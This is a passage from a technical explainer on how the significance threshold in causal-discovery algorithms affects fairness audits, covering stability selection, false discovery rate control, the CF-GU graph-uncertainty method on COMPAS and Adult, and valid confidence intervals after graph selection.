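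An arrow also does not show which group is worse off, even if it appears at every α. In the logistic regressions that Andrews and colleagues fitted afterwards, age has a negative coefficient for all four kinds of terms, which suggests that children and older patients were less likely to have high counts.

### What general benchmarks add

Machlanski, Samothrakis and Clarke (2023), in *Robustness of Algorithms for Causal Structure Learning to Hyperparameter Choice*, varied the settings of eight algorithms, including PC, FCI and a fast version of GES. Their simulated graphs had 10, 20 or 50 variables and either one or four edges per variable, mostly with 200 or 1,000 rows of data. They found that the choice of algorithm remains crucial, but poorly chosen settings can lead an analyst to pick an algorithm that is not the best for the data.

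This is another reason to be cautious about comparisons that use a single setting for each fairness method. But the benchmark does not show which α is best for a fairness study. Machlanski and colleagues measure the distance to the true DAG, so their metric penalizes PC for leaving an edge undirected even when the data cannot determine its direction.

PC can perform poorly even with a well-chosen α. When tuning a setting would have required the true graph, Montagna and colleagues gave each algorithm the best value for each dataset, and these settings presumably included PC's α. On dense graphs with 20 variables and 1,000 rows, PC and GES still had lower F1 scores than random guessing, even though the scoring treated undirected edges as correct where possible. Both did significantly better than chance on smaller, sparser graphs. The data in most of these experiments were nonlinear, but Montagna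 and colleagues attribute PC's failure mainly to near-violations of faithfulness, which are common in large, dense graphs.

### Ways to choose a threshold without the true graph

According to Machlanski and colleagues, a common approach is to choose the settings that give the most stable graph across random samples of the data. For example, an analyst could draw 100 random halves of the dataset, run PC on each at several values of α, record how often each edge appears, and pick an α at which the graphs mostly agree.

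A graph can be stable but wrong. In the earlier example, where disability lowers both years of manual work and weekly hours, these two features have a correlation of only 0.045. If PC fails to detect this correlation, its graph wrongly shows both features as causes of disability. The table shows how PC would behave in independent samples of 500 applicants.

| α | Samples in which PC detects the correlation | Pairs of samples that disagree |
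| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 6% | 11% |
| 0.05 | 17% | 29% |
| 0.10 | 27% | 39% |

The most stable choice of α is also the one that gives wrong results most often. At the extreme, an α close to zero always gives an empty graph, which is perfectly stable. Practical methods that select α for stability therefore set a maximum instability and choose the densest graph below it. This limit does not help with a false edge due to a hidden common cause, because such an edge can appear in every sample.

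**Out-of-sample prediction.** Machlanski and colleagues also describe a method by Biza and colleagues (2022) for judging a graph by how well it predicts new data. The analyst learns a graph at each α from part of the data, fits models that follow the graph's structure, and measures their accuracy on the rest. The method penalizes missing edges and, more weakly, superfluous ones.

Prediction cannot distinguish between Markov equivalent graphs, since they fit equally well, and it is also insensitive to weak edges. Adding a link with a partial correlation of 0.045 reduces the unexplained variance by only 0.2%, even though that link determines the verdict in the disability example.

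**False discovery rate control** aims to limit the expected share of false edges among those the algorithm keeps. One version stores the largest p-value from all the tests of each pair, because a single non-significant test is enough to remove the pair's edge. With m pairs and a target rate q, it finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest of these p-values is at most kq/m, then keeps the edges with the k smallest p-values.

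The effective threshold then adapts to the graph. If q is 5%, variables have two neighbours on average, and the method finds nearly all the true edges, the threshold is about 0.007 with 15 variables and 0.002 with 45. A fixed α of 0.01 therefore becomes increasingly lax as the graph grows. The simple formula also assumes that the p-values are independent or positively related in a certain way. Correcting for arbitrary dependence makes the threshold over five times stricter with 15 variables. Even then, the guarantee can fail if PC wrongly deletes an edge and so never runs a test that would have removed another. The method also doesn't limit the number of missed edges or wrong edge directions.

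An analyst can list the independences that a learned graph implies and test them on data that PC has not used. Many rejections suggest that the graph is missing edges. But these tests also need a significance level, and they favour dense graphs. A complete graph, for example, always passes because it implies no independences to test.

Checking the implied dependences also helps. In the disability example, the wrong graph implies that years and hours are independent, and a test at α = 0.05 on a second sample of 500 would reveal the error only 17% of the time. The same graph wrongly implies that they become dependent once we know whether someone is disabled, and a test at that level would find no dependence in 95% of samples. Failing to find a dependence doesn't prove that none exists, but it is a reason to doubt the graph's arrows.

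### Why the most accurate graph may not give the fairest predictor

All these methods aim for a good graph overall, but a fairness method may depend on only a few of its edges. For those edges, adding a false one and missing a true one can have very different consequences.

Suppose that 5% of 1,000 applicants are disabled and that half of all applicants have done manual work, which raises the risk of disability from 3.5% to 6.5%. A firm's model adds 20 points for manual experience. Disability lowers applicants' typing scores, which reduces their total by three points on average. Since 65% of disabled applicants and 49% of the others have manual experience, disabled applicants score 0.2 points higher on average than the others. An auditor has to adjust for manual work to see the three-point disadvantage.

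Assume the auditor knows that manual work came before disability, so any edge between them must point to disability. If PC misses this edge, ℓ-IFair and C-IFair will adjust for nothing and treat the model as almost perfectly fair. The next table gives the chance that PC's first test detects the link, and the number of false edges that would survive the first round in a 15-variable graph if all other pairs were unrelated.

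| α | Link between manual work and disability detected | False edges elsewhere |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 34% | 1 |
| 0.05 | 59% | 5 |
| 0.10 | 70% | 10 |

A significance level of α = 0.01 gives the best graph by the usual measure, the number of wrong edges, but α = 0.10 is twice as likely to reveal the unfairness.

The false edges may have little effect on the estimate. Suppose one of them makes a driving licence look like a cause of disability. The auditor then compares disabled and other applicants separately among people with and without a licence, and the estimate is still three points on average. A chance correlation of 0.08 between licences and disability increases the estimate's variance by less than 1%. In general, extra adjustment features cause no bias if the adjustment set contains every true parent of A and nothing that A influences. The parents block every back-door path,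 and the extra features cannot block an effect of A or open a new path.

With many false parents the loss of precision can become serious. Ten binary ones divide applicants into up to 1,024 groups, and with only 50 disabled applicants most groups would contain none. There are also several situations in which the asymmetry fails altogether:

- **The extra feature is an effect of A.** Suppose disability lowers the typing score by one unit, which the model values at three points, and typing speed affects output in a trial week. If output is the typing score plus equally variable noise, adjusting for output halves the measured effect to 1.5 points.
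- **The false edge changes other directions.** In the earlier hiring graph, a false edge between gender and education removed every arrow. Near A, such an error can turn an effect into an apparent cause.
- **Nothing causes A.** If A is gender, there is no parent to miss, and any edge into A is an error.
- **The auditor wants to prove direct discrimination.** A false edge from gender to the hiring decision then leads to a false accusation.

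Errors in edges out of A have similarly unequal effects on methods that use only non-descendants of A. A missing edge can make an unsafe feature look safe, while a false edge usually just excludes a harmless feature and lowers accuracy.

Some missed edges matter even though they are not needed for adjustment. Zhao (2026), in *How long must an honest confidence interval be after causal discovery?*, separates weak edges into "benign" and "malignant" ones. In Zhao's simplest example, Z could be a confounder or a mediator of the effect of X on Y, and W influences X. A weak edge between X and Z is benign because the two possible graphs then imply almost the same effect. A weak edge from W to X is malignant because the effects implied by the two graphs still differ by a fixed amount even as the edge vanishes and the graphs become Markov equivalent.

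In the hiring example, W could be a childhood illness that causes disability. Suppose the auditor does not know whether manual work preceded disability. If PC finds the edges linking disability to the illness and to manual work, and the illness is unrelated to manual work, it correctly makes disability a collider. If PC misses the edge from the illness, it cannot orient the edge between manual work and disability. The effect of disability is −3 points if that edge points one way and +0.2 if it points the other. The verdict therefore depends on the edge from the illness, even though the auditor does not need that edge for adjustment.

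This supports using a higher α than one would choose for overall accuracy, at least around A, when A can have causes and the data are limited. Zhao cites a similar proposal by Malinsky (2024) to limit wrongly deleted edges and favor denser graphs when the aim is to estimate an effect. Background knowledge about time also helps, because it prevents the extra edges from making effects look like causes.

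### CF-GU: many graphs instead of one

An auditor can compute the fairness verdict under many graphs instead of searching for one good graph. *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty* (Valério, Zerva and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for this called CF-GU.

1. Specify background knowledge, such as a causal order or forbidden edges.
2. Draw bootstrap samples, which are samples of the same size as the training data, drawn with replacement.
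3. Learn a CPDAG from each. Valério and colleagues use BOSS, an algorithm that searches over orderings of the variables for the graph with the best score.
4. List every DAG in each equivalence class and put them all in one "bag".
5. Fit equations to each DAG and use them to calculate what each person's features would have been with a different sensitive attribute. If being a local raises income by 0.2, for example, a local with an income of 0.9 would have had 0.7 as an immigrant.
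6. Give the changed features to the classifier and count how many predictions switch.

The main results are the positive switch rate (the share of negative predictions that become positive) and the negative switch rate (the share of positive predictions that become negative). CF-GU reports the mean of each over the bag, with a 95% interval.

It also measures how much the graphs disagree. If a directed edge appears in a share p of the DAGs, its entropy is

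H = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

CF-GU averages this over all the edges that appear at least once and divides by ln 2. The result is 0 if all the DAGs are the same and 1 if each of these edges appears in exactly half of the DAGs.

Valério and colleagues compared several sets of assumptions in a simulation with 1,000 rows, a binary attribute A and two features. The table shows the results for a logistic regression when A changes from 0 to 1.

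| Background knowledge | DAGs in the bag | Entropy | Positive switch rate (95% interval) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 327 | 0.77 | 20.5% (0–60.0%) |
| A precedes both features | 109 | 0.37 | 57.9% (50.0–66.7%) |
| Fuller causal order | 100 | 0.15 | 57.6% (50.0–62.6%) |
| No arrow from A to X₁ | 209 | 0.54 | 0.4% (0–6.7%) |
| No arrow from A to X₂ | 100 | 0.83 | 18.4% (0–59.2%) |

The 327 DAGs in the first row came from 100 bootstrap samples and only two different CPDAGs. With three variables, this is possible only if 91 samples gave a chain, whose class contains three DAGs, and nine gave a complete graph, whose class contains six. The samples therefore largely agreed on the equivalence class, and most of the uncertainty was about the edge directions. Only one of the three DAGs in the chain's class has A influencing the features. The average of 20.5% mixes rates near 58% with rates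 near zero, so hardly any graph in the bag has a rate close to it. The average also gives a complete graph twice the weight of a chain, only because its class is larger.

The fourth row shows how false background knowledge can mislead an audit. A is random in this simulation, so X₁ cannot influence it. Forbidding the arrow from A to X₁ forces BOSS to draw the opposite one, and the estimated unfairness is then almost zero, with a narrow interval. The interval measures uncertainty given the assumptions, so it does not account for the possibility that an assumption is wrong.

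On COMPAS, with 4,920 people for training and 1,230 for testing, Valério and colleagues put race, age and sex first and forbade edges between them, which reduced the bag from 1,061 DAGs to 352. None of the classifiers used race directly. If white defendants had been Black, between 26.5% and 42.2% of their negative predictions would have become predictions of reoffending, depending on the classifier. If Black defendants had been white, between 28.2% and 39.1% of their positive predictions would have become negative.

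These findings agree with other evidence of racial bias in COMPAS, but the intervals are too narrow to describe the uncertainty about the population. For one classifier, both ends of the interval are 28.8%. A rate of that size has a margin of error of about 2.5 percentage points even if it is calculated from all 1,230 people in the test set. CF-GU leaves out this sampling error because it uses the same test set for every graph.

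On Adult, the results without background knowledge suggested no discrimination by gender, but with high uncertainty. When gender, race, age and native country were placed first, the results showed unfairness to women with high confidence. This analysis used only ten bootstrap samples. The paper reports 29 different CPDAGs and 16 DAGs for the second case, which cannot be right, since ten samples give at most ten CPDAGs.

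The entropy on Adult rose from 0.50 to 0.67 when Valério and colleagues added this knowledge. They suggest that a rise in uncertainty means the data do not support the new assumptions. That seems mistaken here, because occupation cannot cause someone's gender. They also note that the constraints ruled out unrealistic edges that the algorithm had drawn with high confidence. Entropy measures how consistent the graphs are with each other, so it can be low even when they share an impossible edge.

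CF-GU also depends on a threshold, a penalty that was set to 2 in every run. If this multiplies the BIC penalty as in TETRAD's version of GES, it corresponds to an α of about 0.00004 on COMPAS, so weak effects could be missing from nearly every graph in the bag. Bootstrapping also changes the error rate, because it adds a second round of sampling noise that the test does not account for. With PC at α = 0.01, a single test would find a dependence between two unrelated variables in about 7% of bootstrap samples instead of 1%. An auditor could show how the rates depend on the penalty by repeating the procedure at several values.

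### Why intervals are too narrow after graph selection

Many auditors will learn one graph and then calculate a confidence interval for the effect from the same data. Gradu, Zrnic and Wang (2022), in *Valid Inference After Causal Discovery*, call this "double dipping". In their experiments, the usual intervals contain the true effect far less often than they should.

Suppose the true partial correlation between gender and hiring is 0.05. With 1,000 applicants and α = 0.01, a single test keeps the edge in only 16% of samples, those where the estimate exceeds about 0.08. The average estimate in these samples is 0.098, about twice the true value, and a standard 95% interval contains the true value in only 84% of them. In all other samples, the graph has no edge and the auditor reports no effect. The auditor therefore reports an interval containing the true value in about 13% of all samples.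 If the true correlation is zero, the auditor rarely reports an interval, but every interval reported after a rejection at α = 0.01 is wrong because it excludes zero.

The simplest correction is to learn the graph from one half of the data and estimate the effect from the other. This makes the interval valid for the effect that the learned graph implies, but weak edges are harder to detect with half the sample. Gradu and colleagues instead add random noise to a discovery algorithm such as GES. The graph then depends less on the particular sample, and a suitably adjusted interval is valid even though it uses the same data.

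Neither correction helps if the graph is wrong. An auditor whose graph makes the test score a cause of gender can get a valid interval for a meaningless quantity. *Post-selection inference for causal effects after causal discovery* (2024) instead targets the effect in the true graph, and notes that this distinguishes it from the approach of Gradu and colleagues. Its method generates many graphs by resampling, calculates an interval from each at a slightly higher confidence level, and takes the union. This union can be very wide if the graphs disagree about whether to adjust for a feature.

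Zhao proves that some of this width is unavoidable in linear Gaussian models without hidden common causes. Near a malignant weak edge, the width of a valid interval cannot shrink towards zero as the sample grows. For benign edges, in 8,186 of the 8,426 cases with five variables, a valid interval can be as short in large samples as if the graph were known. But learning a graph and reporting its standard interval is not a reliable way to get such an interval. In Zhao's four-variable example, the intervals from this procedure contain the true effect too rarely at every significance level.

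Zhao also shows that an auditor can avoid most of the extra length by reporting a set of intervals instead of a single one. In the example with the childhood illness, the possible effects were −3 and +0.2 points. A single interval has to include every value between them, even those that no candidate graph implies, such as −1.5. Two short intervals, one for each direction of the edge between manual work and disability, are more informative. The auditor can also see from them that the fact to establish is whether the manual work came before the disability.
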